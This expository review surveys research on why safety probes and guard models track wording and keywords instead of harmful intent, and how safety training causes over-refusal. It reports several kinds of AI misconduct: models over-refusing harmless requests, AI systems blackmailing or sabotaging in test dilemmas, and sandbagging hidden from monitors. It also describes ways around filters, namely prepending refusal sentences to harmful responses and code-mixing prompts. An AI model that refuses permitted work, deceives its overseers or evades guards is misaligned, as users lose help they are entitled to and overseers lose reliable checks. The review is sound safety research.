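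Codestral-Mamba-7B, a coding model with little safety training, is an extreme case in English. It rarely refuses anything, yet *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts in the model. Strengthening its refusal direction only made its output break down. A model can evidently learn to distinguish harmful requests without learning to decline them. *HARC* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by fine-tuning models to link their harmfulness and refusal directions.

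All these results depend on the harm signal tracking harm itself, and there is good reason to doubt that it does in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues used plainly harmless prompts for comparison, so a direction that responded to alarming words or topics could have separated them from the harmful ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared that kind of test with a harder one based on XSTest. For each test, they trained a probe on English prompts and applied it to translations into nine languages. The table shows the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance.

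| Language | Plainly harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average drop between the two tests was 0.276 in the three low-resource languages, but at most 0.042 in the medium- and high-resource groups. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave much the same result. In Amharic, translation appears to preserve mostly information about whether a prompt is alarming, and little about whether it is harmful.

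Poor translation may explain part of the drop in AUC, because a small translation model could easily lose the innocent sense of an alarming phrase. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The same model translated in both directions, which could hide some errors. The two tests also used different harmful prompts, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop.

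Readings of harm in English are also open to doubt. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, across 15 open models, a plain text classifier matched the readings that were independent of the refusal decision.

The languages in which harm detection looks weakest are also those in which refusal fails most. Swahili and Amharic, for example, are among Aziz and colleagues' six low-resource languages. In the medium-resource languages, where the harm signal remains much stronger, refusal was only nine points lower than in the high-resource ones. Failure to act on detected harm therefore explains Sarvam's failures to refuse in Indian languages well, but it may explain less of the low-resource problem than Aziz and colleagues' title implies.

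## Do safety classifiers and probes detect intent or count keywords?

Many probes and guard models depend on surface cues, which can be alarming words, phrasing typical of one dataset, or an apology. Models' internal states seem to carry information about meaning, but a probe trained on poorly matched examples may not use it.

Developers often run a guard model or probe beside the main model, and either can stop an answer. A detector that reacts to keywords can block a question the main model understood. This may explain why some biology questions put to Claude Fable 5 were blocked. Probes are attractive because they reuse states the main model has already computed. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe needed 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning a separate classifier added about 90 million.

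### Word counts that match a probe

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of ordinary ones, using the model's state at the last token of each prompt. On new prompts from the same two sets, the probes' accuracy was above 98% in nearly every case. A naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words or short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

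This shows that the test was easy, not that the probes count words, since two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. Results on other datasets are more informative. Probes trained on either of two other sets of harmful prompts recognized between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. One of those training sets consists of questions, while AdvBench and the ordinary prompts from Alpaca are mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would label most AdvBench prompts harmless.

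To test for dependence on phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes labelled correctly.

| Model and dataset | Harmful originals | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
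|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Across all the datasets, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points when the content became harmless but the phrasing stayed the same, so these probes weren't detecting harm. They weren't just counting alarming words either, because a keyword counter would have labelled the bread question correctly. GPT-4o had to choose words that sounded like the originals, so some of the rewrites are odd sentences, which may have affected the probes.

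The evidence that the probes respond to trigger words comes from XSTest, where they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions. Even here, phrasing could be partly responsible, because XSTest's questions don't look much like Alpaca's instructions. Testing the probes on questions in the same style but without trigger words would have settled whether phrasing contributed.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models labelled at least 96.5% of each of four datasets correctly. Those datasets contained ordinary or openly harmful prompts, so this was an easier test than the rewrites. The result still suggests that the models detected harm in the AdvBench prompts that the probes missed.

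### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Most studies of detectors report AUROC, which earlier sections call AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three harmful prompts score 1, 2 and 4, and three harmless ones score 3, 5 and 6. The harmful prompt scores higher in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.11. The ranking is almost fully reversed, and flipping the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.89.

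*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. It concludes that the probes had relied on keywords, not intent. The probes must have depended on those words in some way, but a probe that had only lost its cues should fall to about 0.5, which is chance level. An AUROC below 0.10 means the scores still separated the two groups well, but in the wrong direction.

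That calls for a close look at the test set. If the experimenters removed alarming words from the harmful prompts but left some in the harmless ones, a keyword counter would rank the harmless prompts higher. The result would still support the keyword explanation, but the size of the drop would depend heavily on how they edited the prompts. Reversed labels or a very small test set could also produce such a value. Removing the words may also have made some harmful prompts harmless, in which case their labels would be wrong.

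The results in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* look more like a simple loss of cues. The study used probes to detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in language models. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without saying so. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

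### Can a probe recover harmful intent?

Llorente-Saguer (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. The April study covered 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 on other prompts, including some from datasets not used for fitting. They worked almost equally well in models whose refusal direction had been removed, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

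Before fitting the directions, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt. AdvBench's prompts all ended with a full stop and Alpaca's almost never did, so this feature alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that reads the last token, as Wang and colleagues' probes did, could be reading the full stop itself. (Punctuation can't explain their results on HarmBench, whose prompts had none at the end.)

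The main control for alarming words was XSTest. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 12 models.

| Source of harmful prompts | Against Alpaca's ordinary prompts | Against XSTest's harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

XSTest's harmless questions contain alarming words, so a crude keyword counter would probably have done worse on them than on Alpaca. But this control doesn't hold vocabulary fixed, because the harmful prompts came from other datasets instead of XSTest's own matched questions. The two groups therefore also differed in style and topic. Every score was higher against XSTest than against Alpaca, which is suspicious because harmless questions that sound harmful should be harder to separate from harmful prompts, unless something else, such as XSTest's question format, makes them easy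 to identify.

Zhang and colleagues' direction, which separated XSTest's harmless questions from its similarly worded harmful ones, is better evidence that internal states reflect meaning.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) probed 16 models with matched harmful and safe statements. As a control, they replaced the negation word with a meaningless marker, which lowered the probing scores of models that had represented the statements consistently. We wouldn't expect this drop if those representations depended only on alarming nouns and verbs.

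Appending a question to a prompt can also make intent easier for a probe to detect. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) trained probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out one. With a question about intent after each prompt, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.809 to 0.911 in a Llama model and from 0.891 to 0.927 in a Qwen model. Scores changed little on datasets that were already easy. The question may lead the model to work out an answer that the probe can detect.

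A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates needed in deployment. Llorente-Saguer compared the probe with four public detectors on the same prompts, measuring the share of harmful prompts each caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.998 | 99.6 |
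| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.994 | 93.2 |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, average | 0.982 | 79.7 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.939 | 30.4 |

Even a 1% false positive rate is high when few requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The average probe would catch 80 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

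### Training on prompts that share their vocabulary

Contrastive training teaches a probe with minimal pairs. A rule that adds up a score for each word would give two prompts with identical vocabulary the same total, so it couldn't label both correctly when their labels differ. To tell them apart, the probe must use word order, context or some other difference. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes a version called Contrastive Intent Probing, which substantially improved performance on such pairs in a pilot study.

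*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to a guard model on a much larger scale. Its source data include 155,769 harmless prompts, each paired with a harmful prompt on the same topic and sharing as much of its alarming vocabulary as possible. The developers built the harmless prompts around nine kinds of legitimate purpose, so a guard could learn the phrases that usually express those purposes instead of detecting intent. Their claim that intent is the only difference left for the guard to use is therefore too strong.

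Twins are also useful for testing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that look for malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. It compares real attacks with clean twins and reports the results of a word-count classifier alongside those of the probes. If more studies did both, readers could tell much more easily what the probes had learned.

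### How a few biology terms can decide the verdict

Even if a probe scores each token sensibly, the rule for combining the scores can give a few words too much influence. This is a particular problem for streaming probes, which monitor a conversation as the model writes so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied it in conversations about biology and chemistry. Let zₜ be the score of token t in a conversation of T tokens, with positive scores pointing to harm. Three simple rules are:

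Mean: z = (1/T) × Σ zₜ

Maximum: z = the largest zₜ

Softmax: z = Σ wₜzₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ), with the last sum taken over all tokens s

Suppose a harmless conversation has 99 tokens that each score −2 and one token, the name of a pathogen, that scores 6. The mean is −1.92, so the verdict is harmless. The maximum is 6, so the verdict is harmful. Under softmax, the pathogen's name gets 97% of the weight and the total is 5.7, so one word also produces a harmful verdict.

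Recent streaming probes reduce this problem by first averaging each token with the 15 before it:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single pathogen name can now raise a window's average only to −1.5, but five such terms in a row raise it to 0.5, and a rule that uses the highest window average would still classify the conversation as harmful. The probe that He and colleagues used as their main baseline instead weights windows by softmax during training, which also emphasizes the highest-scoring ones.

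He and colleagues propose averaging the K highest windows, with K set to 8:

z = (1/K) × (sum of the K largest values of mₜ)

They describe this as requiring several windows to support a verdict. But neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so these windows needn't come from separate parts of the conversation. In the example with five consecutive terms, 12 windows contain all five (if enough text follows), so the average of the top eight is still 0.5.

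Their other change is a penalty for uneven scores, which applies only to harmless conversations during training:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−mₜ/2))

μ = Σ pₜmₜ / Σ pₜ

penalty = Σ pₜ(mₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

The weight pₜ is larger for more suspicious windows, and μ is the weighted average score. A few score spikes in an otherwise low-scoring conversation produce a large penalty. The training loss adds 0.01 times this penalty to the usual classification loss, which discourages the probe from reacting sharply to isolated technical terms.

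In He and colleagues' headline result, the share of harmful conversations caught at a fixed 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% compared with strong streaming baselines. This is probably a rise in percentage points, because they also report a gain of 16.80%, which is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Those two figures are for biology conversations in Llama-3.1-8B and use a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Chance on this measure is about 2%, compared with 50% for ordinary AUROC. The top-eight rule alone reached 78.83%, while adding only the penalty to the baseline gave 68.99%, so most of the gain came from the top-eight rule.

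Scores depended heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. One test compared biological attacks with ordinary chats, and another compared biology conversations that broke the rules with ones that didn't. On the same low-false-positive measure, a probe that uses only the highest-scoring window scored 93.41% on the first test and 19.58% on the second. The method from He and colleagues scored 96.00% and 68.29%, so it was much better at separating conversations on the same subject, though still far from reliable.

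To test directly for reliance on keywords, they also wrote 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, that each contained one of 64 alarming biology terms. Every probe and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on this test. The new method beat the streaming baseline by 1.53 AUROC points in Llama and 2.66 in Qwen, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 on the main biology tests. A larger gain on keyword-heavy prompts would be expected if the method reduces reliance on keywords. Most probes still flagged players asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

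The probes work much better on disguised text when the main model can read it. When Llama received text in ciphers it didn't know, the probes' AUROC was 0.57 to 0.67. After He and colleagues trained Llama to read the ciphers, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99, even though the probes weren't retrained. The probes therefore don't need the original spelling, but this doesn't show that they detect intent, because the model may have recovered only the alarming words.

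### Guard models and trigger words

Guard models vary a lot in their sensitivity to cues. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three phrases typical of attempts to hijack a model. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.77% with one phrase to 10.62% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. ShieldGemma had no false positives with any number of phrases, but it also caught few harmful prompts in Llorente-Saguer's test, so it may have avoided false positives only because it rarely flags anything.

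Mistakes in the test labels can make a guard look more dependent on keywords than it is. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged figurative uses of words such as "punish", but that many of its other apparent errors were on prompts that arguably deserved a flag. Training a guard to explain its labels as well as predict them may reduce the real errors. In most of the comparisons in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), guards trained this way had fewer false positives on XSTest than guards trained on labels alone.

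### Mistaking a refusal phrase for a safe response

Guard models also check responses, and a cue in the response can make them too lenient. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards. In one, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". A guard could learn from this that any response with a refusal phrase is safe, even if harmful instructions follow.

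To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. The failure rate was the share of all harmful responses for which any of three such sentences changed the guard's label from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they used three sentences that expressed no refusal.

| Guard | Failures with a refusal sentence (%) | Failures with a control sentence (%) |
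|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 5.57 | 5.28 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard initially detected only 67.38% of the harmful responses, so the added sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. The two Nemotron guards were trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses, such as offers of other help and explanations of the danger. This may be why refusal phrases affected them so little, although the guards differ in other ways too.

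The effect also depended on the meaning of the added phrase. A fragment that expressed no refusal never changed WildGuard's label, while a two-word refusal changed it in 4.63% of cases and a complete refusal with an apology in 37.72%. WildGuard seems to detect the idea of refusing and give it too much weight, which is more sophisticated than keyword matching but still a shortcut. This could distort experiments on refusal that use a guard to judge responses, because the guard might label as safe a response that declines but then gives harmful help.

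Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards without retraining them. They learned an on-off switch for every attention head and MLP neuron, so that the components left on reproduced the guard's correct labels and the ones turned off reproduced its mistakes. The objective also kept the second group small. They then permanently disabled that group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on one test set and from 20.35% to 4.14% on another. The repair also worked when the refusal sentence came in the middle or at the end, although the researchers had chosen the components using only sentences at the start. On the first test set, the share of harmful responses the guards caught rose overall from 71.63% to 76.70%. Their average F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, fell slightly, so the repaired guards must also have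 flagged more harmless responses.

### Code-mixed prompts

Code-mixing had a small overall effect on the safety classifier ShieldGemma. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for image generators from people in Ghana, Nigeria and India. They translated the non-English parts of the code-mixed prompts into English and compared ShieldGemma's labels for the two versions.

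| | English version safe (%) | English version unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Code-mixed version safe** | 92.97 | 2.13 |
| **Code-mixed version unsafe** | 1.57 | 3.33 |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of prompts in English. Of those, 39% (2.13% of all prompts) passed when code-mixed, which Rastogi and colleagues present as a way around the filter. But another 1.57% of prompts were flagged only when code-mixed, so the share flagged fell only to 4.90%. With Perspective API, a tool that scores toxicity, 5.27% of prompts passed only when code-mixed and 4.97% passed only in English.

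Mixing languages therefore made the labels inconsistent more than it made them lenient. In one case, ShieldGemma or Perspective API accepted a request for a picture of a man holding a rope but flagged it when the word for rope was in Hausa. We also can't tell from the labels which version a filter judged correctly, because the researchers encouraged participants to write prompts that looked harmless as text but produced harmful images.

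## Why does safety training attach refusal to wording, and what training targets meaning?

Chat models learn shortcuts much as safety classifiers do. When a developer trains a model to refuse a harmful request, any part of the request can become a cue for refusal, including harmless details and ordinary phrases. Training on stock refusal sentences seems to make this worse. Several changes to the training data or the objective greatly reduce over-refusal while making models slightly less safe. But researchers have rarely tested the retrained models on mildly worded harmful requests, so it is often unclear whether a model has learned to respond to meaning or only to a better set of cues.

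### Refusing what remains after the harm is gone

Xue and colleagues removed the harm from training requests and checked whether models still refused the rewritten versions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request, changing only what was needed to make it harmless. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new version, they generated another.

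They then fine-tuned two models with the weighted loss described earlier, in which α is the weight on refusing harmful requests. With α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. With α = 0.2, answering harmless requests gets four times the weight of refusing harmful ones. The Llama 3 model was a version without safety restrictions. For Llama 2, each training refusal began with a few compliant words, which was meant to stop refusal from depending only on how a reply starts. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

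| Request | Llama 3, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | Llama 2, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

The 71.4% is better evidence than the 100%, because a model that learns only from refusals may come to refuse almost anything. The model that scored 71.4% also learned from ordinary requests with helpful answers, and it still refused most harmless requests that otherwise matched its harmful training examples.

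Refusal falls as a request moves away from the original, as Xue and colleagues conclude, but new wording alone has little effect. The paraphrases in the second row kept every object, event and action, and refusal fell by less than one percentage point. It fell much further when the rewrites dropped parts of the content. The models apparently attached refusal more to what the harmful requests were about than to their exact phrasing. Individual words could still play a part, since a paraphrase of the filing-cabinet request still mentions a filing cabinet.

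Many of the cues a model learns, such as "filing cabinet" and "documents", are words few people would call alarming. A list of dangerous words would miss these cues, and so would a test that only inserts or removes dangerous words.

In another comparison, Xue and colleagues mixed the refusals with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, and Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and 99% of database questions. They suggest that database terms such as "drop" and "execute" look dangerous out of context. That can't explain the maths refusals, so part of the over-refusal must be a general shift towards refusing rather than a response to particular cues.

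*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread of refusal through the way training changes a model. A training step on one prompt also affects the model's responses to others, roughly in proportion to a measure of similarity, K:

change in the chance of refusing prompt x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is the harmful prompt in the training step. K is high when the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its parameters in similar ways. The researchers measured K for samples of 25 prompts of each type. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and it stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Each training step that taught the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones that sound harmful. For a time, Qwen2.5-1.5B had about a 10% chance of refusing even a question about hurricanes.

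### Refusal sentences and reasons

The response a model learns to imitate also matters. *Refuse without Refusal*, by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, separates the stock refusal in a typical safety response, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", from the reason for refusing, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties.

They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier training as assistants, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Only the safety responses changed between runs. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that the model properly answered, and the second is the percentage of harmful requests from another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, that it complied with.

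| Model | Refusal sentence only | Sentence and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 / 2 | 39 / 2 | 71 / 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56 / 1 | 49 / 0 | 75 / 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 / 0 | 44 / 3 | 68 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 / 0 | 37 / 2 | 65 / 3 |

Removing the refusal sentence but keeping the reason increased proper answers to harmless questions by 24 to 32 points. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 6 points, but it differed by at most 3 points when GPT-5.1 judged the responses. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

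Models trained on reasons cut to one sentence, about as short as the refusal sentences, still answered far more harmless questions than models trained on refusal sentences alone, so length doesn't explain the benefit. Detail did help, as Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions when each reason named the requested act and 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". Compliance on MaliciousInstruct was also higher with the detailed reasons (5% compared with 2%).

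The apology's fixed form seems to matter more than its meaning. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions. It answered 55% when they used 15 different refusal sentences instead of the stock one, and 60% when they put the stock sentence at the end of the response. Perhaps a fixed opening lets the model decide whether to refuse just by choosing its first word, and a few cues in the request can determine that choice. Even without any refusal sentence, Llama failed to answer 29% of the questions properly, so the sentence is only part of the cause.

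Their keyword experiment measured the dependence on cues most directly. They trained one model for each of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each model's training data included refusal sentences only in the roughly 51 responses to harmful requests that contained its word. The responses to other harmful requests gave only reasons. Each model then answered 50 harmless questions for every word. On questions containing its own word, a model's answer rate was on average 11 percentage points lower than that of the other four, with gaps ranging from 6 to 16.5 points. The other models had seen about as many refusal sentences, so the drop came from the link with a particular word. Fifty questions are too few to measure each gap precisely, but all five models answered fewer questions containing their own word than the other models did.

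A second measurement is harder to interpret. Kim and Kim masked one token at a time in 79 XSTest questions and recorded how much this changed Llama's certainty about its first word. They judged that the model relied on alarming tokens in 61% of cases and meaningless ones in 30% after training with refusal sentences, and on meaningful tokens in 99% after training on reasons alone. But a model that begins "I'm sorry" has already committed to refusing at the first word, while the first word of a reason settles very little, so the results for the two kinds of training may describe different decisions.

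Anthropic also found that including reasons in training data helped in a different setting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered this only to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

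Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on a surface cue. However, Kutasov and colleagues did not study refusals of users' requests, and the post reports no tests of over-refusal or rewording. The experiment supports the general idea that explanations generalize better than bare examples, but it doesn't show that explanations make refusals depend on meaning.

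### Harmless versions of the harmful requests

If models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests, one possible remedy is to train them to answer those parts. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful training data. The table gives results for Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before training (%) | With generic examples (%) | With matched examples (%) |
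|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmful HEx-PHI prompts not refused | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples worked much better on every test of harmless prompts, though there were only about one-ninetieth as many. The paper says they brought refusals below the untrained model's level, but none of its supervised fine-tuning results show this. The model trained on them still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

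Safety fell slightly, and it fell more under reinforcement learning, where failures to refuse on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% with generic examples to 25.3% with matched ones. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by stock phrases throughout, so some of these failures may be vague or muddled replies.

The closeness of the match matters as well as the quality of the examples. When the researchers trained on looser rewrites of the same requests, missing one or more elements, refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, about as many as with Alpaca. Failures to refuse on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

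### Pushing harmful and harmless prompts apart

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before safety training, called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR). This stage teaches the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful differently, and involves no refusals at all. It uses Circle loss, which compares the model's states for pairs of prompts at a middle layer. If s is the cosine similarity between two states, the loss for one prompt is

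loss = log(1 + P × N)

P = Σ exp(16 × max(0.75 − s, 0)²), summed over prompts of the same kind

N = Σ exp(16 × max(s − 0.25, 0)²), summed over prompts of the other kind

The loss pushes similarity above 0.75 for prompts of the same kind and below 0.25 for prompts of different kinds. It concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses most and puts little pressure on pairs that it already separates. A harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.9 add about 863 to N, while such a pair adds 1.04 at a similarity of 0.3 and 1 at any similarity below 0.25.

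For the contrastive stage, the researchers used XSTest's 250 harmless questions and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset, and froze the layers after the middle one. This stage took less than a minute of computing time. They then did ordinary safety training with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. They also trained comparison models without the contrastive stage, but added the XSTest questions to the ordinary training data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts that the model answered and the percentage of its responses to 938 harmful prompts that were safe.

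| Model | Ordinary safety training | With XSTest questions added | With DCR first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 72 | 69 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 / 95 | 53 / 95 | 71 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 85 / 91 |

(Two other tables in the paper give 93 instead of 83 for the smallest model.)

The middle column shows that the extra questions alone can't explain the gains. Results on XSTest were even better, but they are weak evidence because DCR had trained on those questions. The method also reduced general ability somewhat. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its answers to the ordinarily trained model's only 46% of the time.

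It is less clear whether DCR taught the models to separate prompts by harm. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they also differed in style and topic, and some of the probes discussed earlier relied on such differences. Pairing XSTest's harmless questions with their harmful counterparts in the same dataset would have made style and topic less useful for telling the two apart.

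The researchers also try to prove that reducing similarity in the middle layer reduces K, but their proof infers A ≤ C from A ≤ B and B ≥ C, which doesn't follow. Their direct measurement is better support, because K between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful fell substantially after DCR.

### Pairs that share a topic

A developer may want a model to discuss a topic but refuse certain requests about it. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues studied this with political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation about an election but still answer factual questions about it.

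Training on refusals alone did not achieve this. In one version, refusals of harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2%, a serious problem that the first two results don't show.

López-Ávila and colleagues then had a language model turn harmful training requests into pairs on the same topic, with one harmful paraphrase and one harmless request in each. They used a different objective for each side. On harmful requests, the model learned to imitate refusals that it had itself written under instructions to refuse. On harmless ones, it paid a penalty for departing from its original behaviour:

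penalty = Σ p₀(w) × log(p₀(w) / p(w))

The sum covers every possible next token w. The original model assigns w probability p₀(w), and the model in training assigns it p(w). The penalty is zero when the two models make the same predictions, so training on the harmless examples pushes the model to keep answering as it did before.

The main test used 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding 4,986 harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The gap between the two rates grew from 59 points to 83.5, so the retrained model must have handled both prompts correctly in at least 83.5% of pairs.

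This is good evidence of a sharper boundary, because the topic stayed the same within each pair. But the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, and the model may have learned to recognize telltale phrases in the harmless requests. The researchers took political prompts for the test from an earlier source, which they had not fully checked for near-duplicates of the training data. The pair results also come from one model and one topic.

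They also created 11,955 harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous. Adding these to refusal-only training reduced both over-refusal on XSTest and unsafe responses on the general benchmarks in one family of models.

Consistency training works in the opposite way from these pairs. It penalizes a model for responding differently to two prompts that mean the same thing, which should make refusal less sensitive to wording. But a model can be consistent without being right. Xue and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 refused 71.4% of harmless requests and 70.6% of their close paraphrases, so it was highly consistent overall and usually wrong. Consistency training would therefore also need examples that show where the response should change.

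### Reasoning about a policy

Another approach is to train the model to work out why a request is or isn't acceptable before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of the company's safety policies and training them to reason about those policies. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt, records the model's reasoning and answer, and discards unsafe answers. It then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so the model has to learn to recall the policy itself. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning.

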